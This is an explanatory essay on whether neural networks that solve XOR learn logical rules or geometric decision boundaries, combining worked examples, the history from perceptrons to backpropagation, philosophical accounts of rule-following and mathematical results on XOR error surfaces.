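# Whether neural networks learn rules or statistical boundaries: the case of XOR

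## The XOR problem and the two descriptions of its solution

Exclusive or (XOR) is a Boolean function, meaning that its inputs and output can only be 0 or 1. It takes two inputs and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Its truth table, which lists the output for each combination of inputs, has four rows.

| x1 | x2 | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
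| 1 | 1 | 0 |

This table is important in the history of neural networks, which are programs that pass numbers through many simple units and learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. The simplest kind of network cannot reproduce the table's four rows, but a slightly larger one can.

When a network gets all four rows right, people commonly describe what it has learned in one of two ways. A rule description is the claim that the network computes its answers using a stated logical relation among the inputs, in this case "one or the other but not both". A boundary description is the claim that the network divides the space of possible inputs into regions that fit the training points, with no claim about a logical relation. The designer had some function in mind, the intended rule, and would like to know whether the network has learned that function or another one that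 fits the same data. The networks used for XOR are small enough to work through by hand, so one can check whether the two descriptions conflict.

### Why a single unit fails

A unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and adds another number called the bias. A threshold unit outputs 1 if the total is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, learned by adjusting the weights on the inputs to a single output unit of this kind.

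Now treat the four rows of the truth table as the corners of a square, with x1 running across and x2 running up. The unit outputs 1 on one side of the line w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b = 0 and 0 on the other. That line is its decision boundary, the surface in input space where a classifier's answer changes from one class to the other. Two classes are linearly separable if one straight line, or a flat surface in higher dimensions, can divide them. A single threshold unit can therefore compute XOR only if XOR is linearly separable, and it isn't. The four rows would require:

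- (0, 0) gives 0, so b < 0
- (0, 1) gives 1, so w2 + b ≥ 0
- (1, 0) gives 1, so w1 + b ≥ 0
- (1, 1) gives 0, so w1 + w2 + b < 0

Adding the conditions for (0, 1) and (1, 0) gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≥ 0, but adding those for (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives w1 + w2 + 2b < 0, so no values of w1, w2 and b satisfy all four conditions.

The same fact is visible in the picture. The two corners labelled 1 are the ends of one diagonal, and the two labelled 0 are the ends of the other. A line with one class on each side would have to separate the diagonals, which is impossible because they cross at (0.5, 0.5). *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of university lecture notes, gives both proofs and adds that 14 of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs are linearly separable, the exceptions being XOR and its negation.

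Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made this kind of limitation famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, though their theorems go well past XOR. They studied parity, which extends XOR to any number of bits and gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Their machines had a layer of intermediate units feeding one output unit, and they showed that computing parity requires at least one intermediate unit that reads every input. The essay *reading perceptron book* sets out the argument. Parity depends only on how many inputs are 1, so averaging the weights over every reordering of the inputs turns the machine's total into a polynomial in that count. As the count runs from 0 to n, the total has to cross the threshold n times, which takes a polynomial of degree n, and a term of degree n can come only from a unit that reads n inputs. With two inputs, the formula x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 computes XOR, and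 its last term comes from a unit that reads both inputs.

In a comment posted under his name on the forum LessWrong, Minsky objected to readers who reduce the book to a proof that parity is not linearly separable. The book's result was about machines that already had an intermediate layer.

Minsky and Papert proved in the book that a machine can compute certain functions correctly only with weights that grow so fast with the size of the input that storing them takes more memory than a plain list of all the cases. *reading perceptron book* quotes their remark that this "strains the idea that the machine is making some kind of abstraction".

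### Hidden units and backpropagation

A hidden unit sits between input and output, computes a weighted sum, and passes it through a nonlinear function. *XOR Problem & ReLU Networks* (Ma, 2025) shows that without the nonlinearity, two layers in a row amount to a single weighted sum with different weights. The decision boundary therefore stays straight. A common nonlinear function today is ReLU, which returns its input when positive and 0 otherwise.

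Minsky and Papert knew that hidden units could solve XOR, but nobody had a dependable way to find the weights. Training a network means starting with small random weights, showing it examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the targets, and adjusting the weights to reduce that error. The direction of the adjustment is clear for an output unit because each example includes its target, but the examples include no targets for hidden units.

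*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a 1986 book chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, describes how backpropagation fills that gap. Each weight changes by the product of a small constant, the sending unit's output, and the receiving unit's error signal. For an output unit, the error signal is the target minus the actual output, multiplied by the slope of the unit's nonlinear function at its current input. For a hidden unit, it is the sum of the error signals of the units it feeds, each weighted by the connecting weight, multiplied by the hidden unit's own slope. Because the method needs a usable slope, which a hard threshold lacks, the chapter uses a smooth S-shaped curve.

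XOR was their first demonstration. One network with a single hidden unit, plus direct connections from inputs to output, solved it after 558 sweeps through the four rows. After training, its hidden unit switched on only when both inputs were 0, and then held the output off. They trained XOR networks hundreds of times and recorded only two failures. Both occurred in a version with two hidden units and no direct connections, where the network settled at an output of 0.5 on two of the rows. In a modern rerun documented as *XOR*, that version succeeded less often, in 25 of 30 random starts.

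Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams presented this as an answer to Minsky and Papert's pessimism about learning in networks with several layers. Minsky replied that backpropagation does not refute any of the book's theorems, since almost all of them concern whether suitable weights exist. He is right about the theorems, because the 1986 work was about finding weights, and everyone already agreed that suitable weights existed for XOR.

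### One network, worked by hand

Take two hidden ReLU units and one output:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- output = h1 − 2·h2, with class 1 if the output is above 0.5

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network gives the correct output for all four rows, but its formulas also define an output for every other point of the plane. Both hidden units depend on the inputs only through their sum, s = x1 + x2. When s is at most 0, both hidden units are 0 and so is the output. When s is between 0 and 1, only h1 is active and the output equals s. When s is above 1, the output is s − 2(s − 1), which is 2 − s. As s increases from 0, the output therefore rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at s = 1 and then falls without limit. It is above 0.5 exactly when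 s is between 0.5 and 1.5. On the plane, these points form a diagonal strip between two parallel lines, with the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0) inside it and (0, 0) and (1, 1) on opposite sides.

*The XOR Problem* gives a second network, made of threshold units, that is easier to read as a rule than the first. One hidden unit outputs 1 when x1 + x2 is at least 0.5, which on the four rows is OR. The other outputs 1 when x1 + x2 is at most 1.5, which on the four rows is "not AND". The output unit gives 1 only when both hidden units do, so the network can be read as a small logic circuit for "at least one input is on, and not both". Each hidden unit also defines a half-plane, and the two half-planes overlap in the same diagonal strip as in the ReLU network, except that this strip includes its two edge lines.

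Both descriptions are therefore true of this network. On Boolean inputs, "OR" and "the sum is at least 0.5" pick out the same rows, and neither describes the unit more accurately. The geometric description also applies to every other input, whereas the logical one covers only the four Boolean points. At (0.3, 0.4), for example, one can still compare the sum with 0.5, but "OR" has no meaning unless someone extends its definition.

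Training can arrive at the same arrangement. The plotted run in *XOR* ended with two roughly parallel boundary lines, described in its documentation as one hidden unit close to OR and another close to AND. Which solution training favours in general is a question for mathematical analysis. The strip also extends to parity. Rumelhart and colleagues found that their trained parity networks counted the inputs that were on. In the idealised version, the first hidden unit comes on if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are, and so on, and the output alternately adds and subtracts these units. With two inputs, this is OR minus AND. With n inputs, it divides the input space into parallel slabs, where the output alternates between 1 and 0 as the sum of the inputs rises. The solution can be described equally well as a rule (count, then check whether the count is odd) or as a set of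 boundaries.

### Three functions that agree on the four rows

The strip is only one of infinitely many ways to extend XOR beyond the truth table. Here it is beside two others.

The strip gives 1 when x1 + x2 lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The quadrant rule rounds each input to 1 if it is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise, then applies XOR to the rounded values. The odd-sum rule applies only to whole-number inputs and gives 1 when x1 + x2 is odd. All three reproduce the truth table.

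| Function | Four Boolean rows | (0.6, 0.6) | (3, 0) | (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip | all correct | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadrant rule | all correct | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Odd sum | all correct | undefined | 1 | 1 |

At (0.6, 0.6), the strip rule gives 1 because the sum, 1.2, is inside the strip, while the quadrant rule rounds the point to (1, 1) and gives 0. The odd-sum rule gives no answer because 0.6 is not a whole number. At (3, 0), the sum is far outside the strip, so the strip rule gives 0. The quadrant rule rounds the point to (1, 0) and gives 1, as does the odd-sum rule, since 3 is odd. At (2, 1), the strip and quadrant rules give 0 and the odd-sum rule gives 1.

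I think the mathematics only partly supports calling the strip a mere boundary and the other two real rules.

The decision boundary of the quadrant rule is a vertical and a horizontal line crossing at (0.5, 0.5). A network can compute this rule if an earlier layer of two threshold units rounds the inputs and passes the results to the OR and "not AND" units. A ReLU network can follow the odd-sum rule only up to some whole number. Along the line x2 = 0, the rule alternates between odd and even at successive whole numbers, but the network's output is made of finitely many straight pieces, so it can cross 0.5 only finitely many times.

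The intended rule doesn't settle which extension is correct either. A designer who thinks of the inputs as noisy signals, where 0.9 stands for 1, wants the quadrant rule, while one who thinks of XOR as the simplest test of whether a sum is odd wants the odd-sum rule. A designer who has only the truth table in mind has no intended output for (0.6, 0.6), so nothing the network outputs there can violate the designer's intention.

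The literature on XOR contains other members of this family. Rumelhart and colleagues drew one by hand in which the output comes on when its total exceeds 0.5. The total is x1 + x2, minus 2 if the single hidden unit is on, which happens when x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5. This network outputs 1 in the strip and also in a second region, where x1 + x2 exceeds 2.5 and subtracting 2 is no longer enough to turn the output off. For non-negative whole numbers, it matches the odd-sum rule up to a sum of 3 and fails at 4. Ma gives a network with two ReLU units, one computing x1 − x2 and the other x2 − x1, that outputs 1 when the inputs differ by at least 0.5. This is arguably the most natural reading of XOR as "the inputs differ". Its 0 region is a band along the diagonal x1 = x2, at right angles to the strip.

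*The XOR Problem* lists x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 and (x1 − x2)² as equivalent formulas for XOR. They are equivalent for binary inputs, because 0 and 1 equal their own squares, but they can differ for other inputs. At (0.6, 0.6), the first formula gives 0.48 and the second gives 0.

### What could count as evidence

If the training data included all four rows, no Boolean input is left to test the network on. A perfect score then shows only that the network fits the table. Every function above also fits it, and so does a stored copy of the table. In *Linear Separation and Learning*, a chapter of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert compare the perceptron with a procedure that copies each example into memory and searches for it when asked. That procedure works for any data set, including XOR, but nobody would say it had learned a rule.

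Evidence has to come from somewhere other than the four training rows, and there are five places to look.

**Withheld rows.** A withheld case is a row left out of training to see what the network outputs for it. Any three rows of a two-input truth table fit exactly two Boolean functions, so the training data don't determine the fourth output. If (1, 1) is withheld, the remaining rows fit both XOR and OR, but a single unit can compute only OR. With more input bits, more rows can be withheld, and each withheld row doubles the number of functions that fit.

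Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that they had trained on every case in most of their experiments, and that on small problems the system sometimes found solutions that did not generalise properly. In one experiment where they did withhold cases, a network read two letters and produced four digits. The first letter determined the first two digits, and the second letter determined the last two. After training on 20 of the sequences, the network got four of five new ones right, and all five in a second run from different starting weights. They concluded that it had "clearly captured the rule". The test was easier than it looks, because every letter in the five new sequences had appeared in the same position four times during training, so the network only had to recombine halves that it could learn separately. XOR can't be split this way, because neither input alone gives any information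 about the answer.

Real-valued inputs such as (0.6, 0.6) help show which surface the network has learned, because the strip and the quadrant rule classify them differently. The network's outputs at these points are evidence about whether it learned the intended rule only if the designer has specified how to interpret values between 0 and 1.

Extra inputs can give a network an easier way to get the training cases right. Rumelhart and colleagues point out that XOR becomes solvable without hidden units if a third input is 1 whenever the first two are both 1. A single unit that tests whether x1 + x2 − 2·x3 exceeds 0.5 is then right on every training case. But if the third input stops tracking the first two, the unit can fail. Given (1, 1, 0), it answers 1, while XOR of the first two inputs is 0. Extra inputs can also be irrelevant, as in sparse parity, where the target is the parity of a few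 bits hidden among many that don't matter. The network then has to find the relevant bits before it can use them.

Someone who has grasped "odd number of 1s" from short strings can apply it to long ones. The networks described so far can't be tested this way because they have a fixed number of inputs, and in the layered parity networks of Rumelhart and colleagues, n bits required at least n hidden units. A network that reads its bits one at a time, reusing the same weights at each step, can be tested on strings longer than those it was trained on. Failure on the longer strings would show that what it learned was tied to the training lengths.

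**Internals.** One can open the network and look for parts that compute OR, AND or a count. This is the only one of the five that examines how the network produces its answers, and it can still be used when training has covered every possible input. The difficulty with the strip applies here too. A unit that looks like OR on the four rows is a half-plane everywhere else, and whether finding it amounts to finding a rule depends on what one thinks following a rule requires.

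## What it would mean for a network to follow a rule

Saying that a network follows a rule can mean three things. The weakest claim is that the network's outputs agree with the rule, which philosophers call conformity. A stronger claim is that the causes inside the network are organised as the rule describes, even though nothing inside states the rule. The rule is then implicit, or tacit. The strongest claim is that the network contains a statement of the rule and uses it to produce its answers, which makes the rule explicit. Each claim needs its own evidence. The hand-built XOR network, with hidden units h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), is a convenient test case for all three.

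### Conformity and explicit rules

Checking whether a network conforms to a rule only requires comparing its outputs with the rule on the inputs the rule covers. The hand-built network is right on all four rows, so it conforms to XOR and to every other function that agrees with XOR on those rows. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes a classifier that tells cats from dogs. If every cat in the data has pointy ears and slitted pupils, and every dog has floppy ears and round pupils, the classifier conforms to a rule about ears and also to a rule about pupils. The two rules give different answers for a floppy-eared dog with slitted pupils, so testing the classifier on one would eliminate one of the rules. Even then, Budding points out, the remaining rule only describes the classifier's behaviour and doesn't identify its cause.

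Following an explicit rule requires much more than conforming to it. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Understanding "Rules"*, compare a driver who stops at a red light because she knows the traffic regulations with one who has never heard of them and stops because the colour is pretty. Both conform to "if the light is red, stop", but only the first follows the rule. For Hahn and Chater, a rule is a statement, possibly unconscious, of a regularity, and following it means that the statement helps to cause the behaviour. They would accept that a system follows a rule if the best available theory of its behaviour uses such a statement. Any evidence can count towards that theory, including how fast the system learns and how well it copes with noisy data.

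A short computer program could meet this standard by storing the line "output 1 if exactly one input is 1" and reading it before every answer. Changing "exactly one" to "at least one", and nothing else, would make the program compute OR. Setting the hand-built network's weight of −2 on h2 to 0 would make it compute OR too. But that weight is only the strength of a connection. It is not a statement about XOR, and no other part of the network interprets it, so the network has no explicit XOR rule.

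A computer that runs the network follows explicit instructions to multiply, add and compare. Hahn and Chater warn that systems built from if-then rules can carry out any computation, so everything counts as rule-based if we can choose any level of description. The computer's instructions are rules of arithmetic, and they would be the same if the network's weights computed AND instead of XOR.

### Davies's account of implicit rules

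The philosopher Martin Davies developed the intermediate claim in "Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks" (1990) and "Two Notions of Implicit Rules" (1995). "Connectionist" was then the usual word for neural-network models. His test is to take several transitions (steps from particular inputs to particular outputs) that fit a common pattern and look for a common cause. In a passage that Budding quotes, Davies describes this cause as "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor". If the system has one, its processing is causally systematic relative to that pattern, and it embodies the rule. If each transition has its own cause, as in a table that stores the answers one by one, the system merely conforms to the rule.

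Budding illustrates the difference with a toy network that answers "Paris" or "Berlin" to prompts about tourist attractions. If one mechanism handles every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, altering it will change the answers to all of them. If the network has memorised each prompt separately, altering the mechanism for one won't change the answers to the others. Two networks that behave identically can therefore respond differently to the same kind of intervention. This matters because W. V. Quine asked in 1970 how anyone could tell which of several sets of rules guides a speaker when all of them fit what the speaker says and the speaker can't state any of them.

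Davies also required the inputs and outputs to mean something, and the inputs that fit the pattern to share a physical property that triggers the common mechanism.

### Does the XOR network pass?

Budding's intervention is easy to do by hand on two XOR networks. The sum network is the hand-built one above. The difference network is Ma's, whose hidden units compute ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1) and whose output adds them. The table gives each network's outputs with one hidden unit held at 0.

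| x1 | x2 | XOR | Sum network without h1 | Sum network without h2 | Difference network without x1 − x2 | Difference network without x2 − x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the sum network, removing h1 changes the answers for (0, 1) and (1, 0) together. On both rows h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, so the network treats them identically from the hidden layer onward. The pattern "exactly one input is on, so answer 1" therefore has a common cause, and the network passes for that pattern. It does not pass for the pattern "the inputs are the same, so answer 0", which has no common cause in this network. The output for (0, 0) is 0 because neither hidden unit is active, but the output for (1, 1) is 0 because h2 cancels h1, so removing h2 changes only the answer for (1, 1).

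The difference network reverses this pattern. Each row with output 1 has its own hidden unit. Removing that unit changes the output for that row alone, as deleting an entry from a stored table would. The two rows with output 0 share an explanation: their inputs are equal, so neither unit activates.

The output unit should not count as a common cause of the four answers in either network, even though all four pass through it. Any network with a single output passes all its answers through that output, including a network with a separate hidden unit for every stored case, so a test that counted the output unit would not rule out any of these networks.

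A better defence of the difference network is to rewrite the rule as "x1 and not x2, or x2 and not x1". This is a correct definition of XOR, and the network has one hidden unit for each half of it. Because Davies's test is relative to a pattern, a network can pass for one wording of XOR and fail for a logically equivalent one. We can use the test to determine which wording matches the network's mechanism, but not whether the network embodies XOR independently of how it is worded.

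XOR is also too small for the test to distinguish a rule from a stored table. Parity on n bits has 2^(n−1) rows with output 1. A stored table built as a network needs a hidden unit for each of those rows, while a network that counts the 1s in the input needs only n. For ten bits, that is 512 units against 10, but for two bits both networks need two. On XOR's four rows, the difference network is the same as the stored table.

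An XOR network may also fail Davies's condition on inputs, which requires them to share a physical property that engages the same mechanism. The rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) have no active input in common. They share only their total, and it is debatable whether a total counts as such a property. Davies thought that networks generally fail this condition if they use distributed representations, in which many units jointly represent each item. For example, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee", so no shared property engages the same mechanism.

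Budding replies that closeness is enough. Large language models, which are trained to predict the next word of a text, place words with similar meanings near one another, and Budding argues that nearby inputs then take similar paths through the network. The main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower elsewhere, and found that the change carried over to differently worded prompts. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. XOR is an awkward case for the weaker condition anyway, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) are about 1.41 apart on the square, while each is only 1 away from both rows with the opposite answer. The sum network brings (0, 1) and (1, 0) together only in its hidden layer, after most of the computation is done.

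Schröder (1998), in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, objects that Davies's criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables, because neither has a single part that mediates all the relevant transitions. Yet a distributed network, unlike a table, may answer correctly on new inputs. Schröder concludes that the criterion needs modifying, which seems right because an account of implicit rules ought to distinguish the two systems.

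### Rules as approximate descriptions

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, held instead that the exact laws of a network are numerical. In his account, the connections act as soft constraints, any of which the others can outweigh, and the network satisfies as many of them as it can. Hard rules may still describe the network's competence, or what it does under ideal conditions, but its actual performance will typically deviate from them because it produces its behaviour without interpreting any rules. Smolensky compared this to physics, where Newton's laws describe everyday objects well although quantum mechanics governs the particles inside them.

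For example, the sum network computes XOR when the weight on h2 is −2, but also at any weight of −1.5 or below. At −1.4, the output for (1, 1) is 2 − 1.4 = 0.6, which is above the threshold, so the network computes OR instead. "It computes XOR" is true across the whole range, and you need the weights to tell how close the network is to the edge of that range and what it does between the corners. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, a 1990 paper on this debate, defends such descriptions by arguing that a competence model picks out a class of algorithms by what they have in common. Classical cognitive scientists also expect the processing to depend on explicit or tacit knowledge of the rules.

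Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, argued that the classical expectation is correct and that networks of the usual kind can't meet it. People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A classical system explains this because both thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, and the system's operations respond to the arrangement. Likewise, one operation infers "A" from "A and B", whatever A and B are. In the networks they had in mind, a node for "A and B" excites a node for "A", and inferring "C" from "C and D" requires separate nodes and a separate connection.

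They said that a classical machine may have its rules built into the wiring, provided that the symbols it works on are explicit and have parts, so their complaint was not that networks lack explicit rules. In their view, a network that handled such symbols would implement a classical system rather than be an alternative to one. *Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate* (1998), a doctoral dissertation, rejects this conclusion, arguing that some networks could count as implementations of classical models only on an implausible reading of "implementation".

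The hand-built XOR network does badly by Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard. Its weights connect to x1 and x2, so someone has to build a second copy to compute the XOR of x3 and x4. A person who knows the rule can apply it to any two statements, including statements that themselves contain "exactly one of". So even a clear pass on Davies's test would leave out something most people expect of a rule.

The two positions predict the same outputs on the truth table but differ on harder inputs. On Smolensky's account, a rule should hold over some range of inputs and fail beyond it. A system that applies its rule to structured symbols should keep following the rule until it runs out of memory or makes an error in execution.

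### Strict conditions and graded similarity

A system can also exploit a regularity without any rule, as Hahn and Chater illustrate with the English past tense. Speakers might have a rule, "add -ed", along with special rules for families such as "sing" and "ring". Or they might inflect an invented verb like "spling" by copying the known verb that sounds most like it. Copying can also give the right forms, because verbs that sound alike tend to form their past tenses alike.

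In other work from the same year, the two authors distinguished rules from similarity by how closely a case has to match. A rule applies only when a case meets its condition in full, whereas a new case can be more or less similar to a stored one.

The sum network combines graded and strict matching. Its output before the final threshold is 1 at (0, 1), 0.8 at (0, 0.8) and 0.6 at (0, 0.6), so it measures how close the inputs come to adding up to 1. The threshold then makes the match strict, so (0, 0.6) belongs to class 1 just as fully as (0, 1) does. Every classifier ends in a similar cutoff, so having one is weak evidence that a network follows a rule.

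The shape of the learned function also does not show whether a network follows a rule. A system could store the four rows of XOR and give each new point the answer of the nearest row. Except at ties, it would compute exactly the quadrant rule, which rounds each input and then applies XOR. Similarity to stored examples alone can therefore produce the function that looks most like a logical rule on the plane.

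The two methods differ when a row is missing. Without (1, 1), the nearest stored rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both have the answer 1, so the similarity method gives 1, but the correct answer is 0. The method fails whichever row is missing, because changing one bit always reverses XOR. A system that gets the missing row right must be using something other than similarity between the raw inputs, though with only one row missing, it could have guessed.

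### Kripke's problem

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a doubt that applies to people as much as to machines. In his example, a man has never added a number as large as 57. His past answers all fit addition, but they also fit a function Kripke calls "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Asked for 68 + 57, the man says 125. Kripke asks what fact about him makes 125, rather than 5, the answer that accords with what he meant by "plus" all along.

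The problem arises even for XOR on two bits, where one can check all four rows, because the three functions that agree on those rows differ elsewhere in the plane. Parity provides a closer parallel. Let "quarity" equal parity for strings of up to 57 bits and 0 for anything longer. If a machine has answered correctly on every string of up to 57 bits, its answers fit both functions. Correct answers on longer strings would rule out quarity, but not a similar function with a higher cutoff. The same problem arises with two bits if the function can change over time, since a machine's record so far also fits "XOR for the first billion questions and its negation afterwards".

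Having an explicit rule doesn't remove the doubt. The program that stores "exactly one input is 1" needs an interpreter for those words, and the interpreter, like any other system, has handled only finitely many cases. A second stored line explaining how to read the first would also need interpreting.

A common reply is that what the man meant depends on what he was disposed to say as well as on what he did say, and he was already disposed to answer 125 before the question came up. Kripke objects that dispositions are finite too, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in. His more serious objection is that dispositions can't account for error. Some people are disposed to forget to carry when they add. If their dispositions determine which function they mean, they are computing some odd function perfectly, and mistakes become impossible. One can try to count only the dispositions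 people have under ideal conditions, but it is hard to say which conditions are ideal without already knowing which answers are correct.

Kripke found the same difficulty with machines. A machine can jam or melt, and whether a given output is a malfunction depends on what its designer meant it to compute, not on the physical object alone.

### What access to every weight adds

A trained network is in one respect much easier to study than Kripke's man, because anyone with its weights can calculate its output for any input, including inputs it has never been tested on. Nobody can list a person's dispositions in this way. The weights also make Davies's interventions possible, so we can use them to study the network's internal organisation as well as its answers.

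The weights don't select a single logical wording, since "at least one and not both" and "exactly one" both fit the sum network. They also don't settle Kripke's problem of what counts as an error. Suppose the sum network runs on a chip that stores numbers in 32-bit format, and it receives the inputs 0.5 and 0.000000001. The formula gives a total slightly above 0.5, so its answer is 1. The chip can't represent a number that close to 0.5, so it rounds the total to 0.5 and answers 0. This is a mistake if the designer meant the formula, but not if the designer meant whatever the chip does. Someone who knows every weight and exactly how the chip rounds would still have to ask the designer which it was.

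## Mathematical results on the boundary that training finds

Someone who builds an XOR network by hand chooses its boundary, but a trained network's boundary depends on where gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of error, stops. Mathematicians have proved several theorems about where it stops on XOR and on larger problems built from XOR. Each theorem assumes a particular network, training procedure and set of test inputs. The test inputs matter most for deciding whether the network learned a rule.

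### The error surface of the smallest network

The smallest XOR network without direct connections from input to output has two hidden units and nine weights, including biases. Each setting of the weights gives a total squared error over the four rows of the truth table, so the error forms a surface over a nine-dimensional space. Gradient descent moves downhill on this surface. It can get stuck in a local minimum, a hollow whose bottom is higher than the surface's lowest point, or slow down near a saddle point, where the surface is level but still slopes down in some directions. The failed runs that Rumelhart and colleagues recorded, with an output of 0.5 on two rows, appeared to be stuck in local minima.

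In 1991 Lisboa and Perantonis published five settings of the weights as examples of true local minima. Bland re-examined them in *Learning XOR* (1998), a survey of the whole error surface. He began with threshold units, so each of the three units computes one of the 14 linearly separable functions of two inputs. Of the 14³ = 2,744 possible combinations, sixteen compute XOR. These sixteen fill about 0.08% of the weight space if every weight is equally likely to take any value within fixed limits. When Bland replaced the thresholds with S-shaped curves, the edges of the regions shifted, but there were still sixteen regions that computed XOR.

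He then ran backpropagation from one starting point in each of the 2,744 combinations. Sixteen were already solutions, 408 more reached one, and the other 2,320 (85%) stalled. For every stalled run, he used a computer search to find a path of small steps that led to a solution without the error ever rising. He also found such paths for all five of Lisboa and Perantonis's points, and concluded that the error surface has exactly 16 minima, all of them solutions.

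A numerical search for local minima can miss a narrow ridge, and it covers only the points it starts from. Hamey (1998), in *XOR has no local minima*, reported a proof that the XOR error surface has none. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1999), in *The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network*, proved that the surface has regions of local minima and that a strictly descending path still leads from every finite point to zero error, although the two results sound contradictory.

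Both results can hold because the local minima lie at infinity. The S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−z)) approaches 1 as its input z grows but never reaches it. If a hidden unit were exactly at its limit on two or more rows, small changes to its incoming weights would not change its output on those rows, and the error surface could be level around that point. Fukumizu and Amari (1999) write in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* that the points Lisboa and Perantonis found correspond to minima with infinite weights, and that the finite region has none.

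A computer reaches the limit early because it rounds. The sigmoid's output rounds to exactly 1 once z passes about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic, or about 37 in 64-bit arithmetic. Its slope, which is the output times one minus the output, then rounds to 0, and the unit's incoming weights stop changing. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers give a similar explanation for why experiments with higher precision find fewer "local minima".

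Gradient descent may still miss a descending path even when one exists. Many of Bland's paths were curved, with some weights moving away from their final values before moving back toward them. Gradient descent takes the steepest way down at each point, which on his plateaus meant increasing all the weights slightly forever. His 85% figure is also partly due to his starting weights, which were mostly large, and fewer runs stalled when they were smaller.

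Small changes to the network or the error measure change the answer:

- With one hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output, every minimum has zero error, and training reaches one with probability 1, as Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1996), in *The Error Surface of the Simplest XOR Network Has Only Global Minima*, proved.
- With three hidden units, there is a region of local minima with non-zero error, according to Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1999), in *A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network*. Researchers had assumed that three hidden units were enough to rule this out for four training cases.
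- With a penalty on large weights, Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, found poor minima by numerical search. The number of minima grew with the number of hidden units and shrank as the penalty increased.

Whether training gets stuck also depends on how the weights represent the boundary. Fukumizu and Amari take the best network of a given size and split one hidden unit into two copies that divide its output weight between them. Every division gives the same function, but under a condition they state, some divisions give local minima and others give saddle points. Two networks can therefore have identical boundaries when only one of them can be improved by a small change to its weights.

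### Which boundaries the solutions draw

The 16 solutions in Bland's list have two kinds of boundary. In eight of them, one hidden unit separates (0, 0) from the other three corners and the other unit separates (1, 1). The two lines enclose a corridor containing (0, 1) and (1, 0), as in the strip. In the other eight, the hidden units separate (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the corridor contains the two corners with output 0, as in Ma's difference network. The first kind corresponds to "at least one and not both", and the second to versions of "one without the other".

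Bland's volumes for threshold units add up to twice as much weight space for the second family as for the first. Among randomly drawn weights that compute XOR, two-thirds would therefore belong to the second family. These volumes don't determine which family gradient descent finds more often, because its starting point and path also matter.

Neither family includes the quadrant rule, whose boundary is two crossing lines. With only two hidden threshold units, each would have to represent one of the lines, and the output unit would have to compute the XOR of their outputs, which a single unit can't do.

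### Wider networks on the four rows

Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, gave what they describe as the first proof that gradient descent converges on the classic XOR problem. They write the inputs as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. Their network must give a positive output when the inputs are equal and a negative one when they differ. The network has k hidden ReLU units that add to the output and k that subtract from it, all without biases. Training changes only the weights from the inputs to the hidden units.

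The smallest k that can represent the function is 2. At that size, gradient descent ends with an error on at least one row with probability at least 0.75, because the units start with random directions. Each adding unit initially responds to either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), since a ReLU unit without a bias can't respond to both. The network needs one of each, but the two adding units start on the same side half the time, and so do the two subtracting units. Both pairs are therefore split correctly only a quarter of the time.

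When k is above 16, the proof shows that training has a more than 99.7% chance of getting all four rows right within a few dozen steps. Having every unit start on the same side is then about as unlikely as tossing 17 or more heads in a row. During training, the adding units cluster around the directions (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the subtracting units around (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

We can use these clusters to work out roughly what the network does between the corners. If all four had the same total weight, the output would be proportional to |x1 + x2| − |x1 − x2|. This is positive exactly when x1 and x2 have the same sign, so the network would compute the quadrant rule, with the two axes as its boundary. But the theorem doesn't guarantee equal weights, and if one cluster has 1.5 times the weight of its neighbour, the part of the boundary between them tilts by about 11 degrees.

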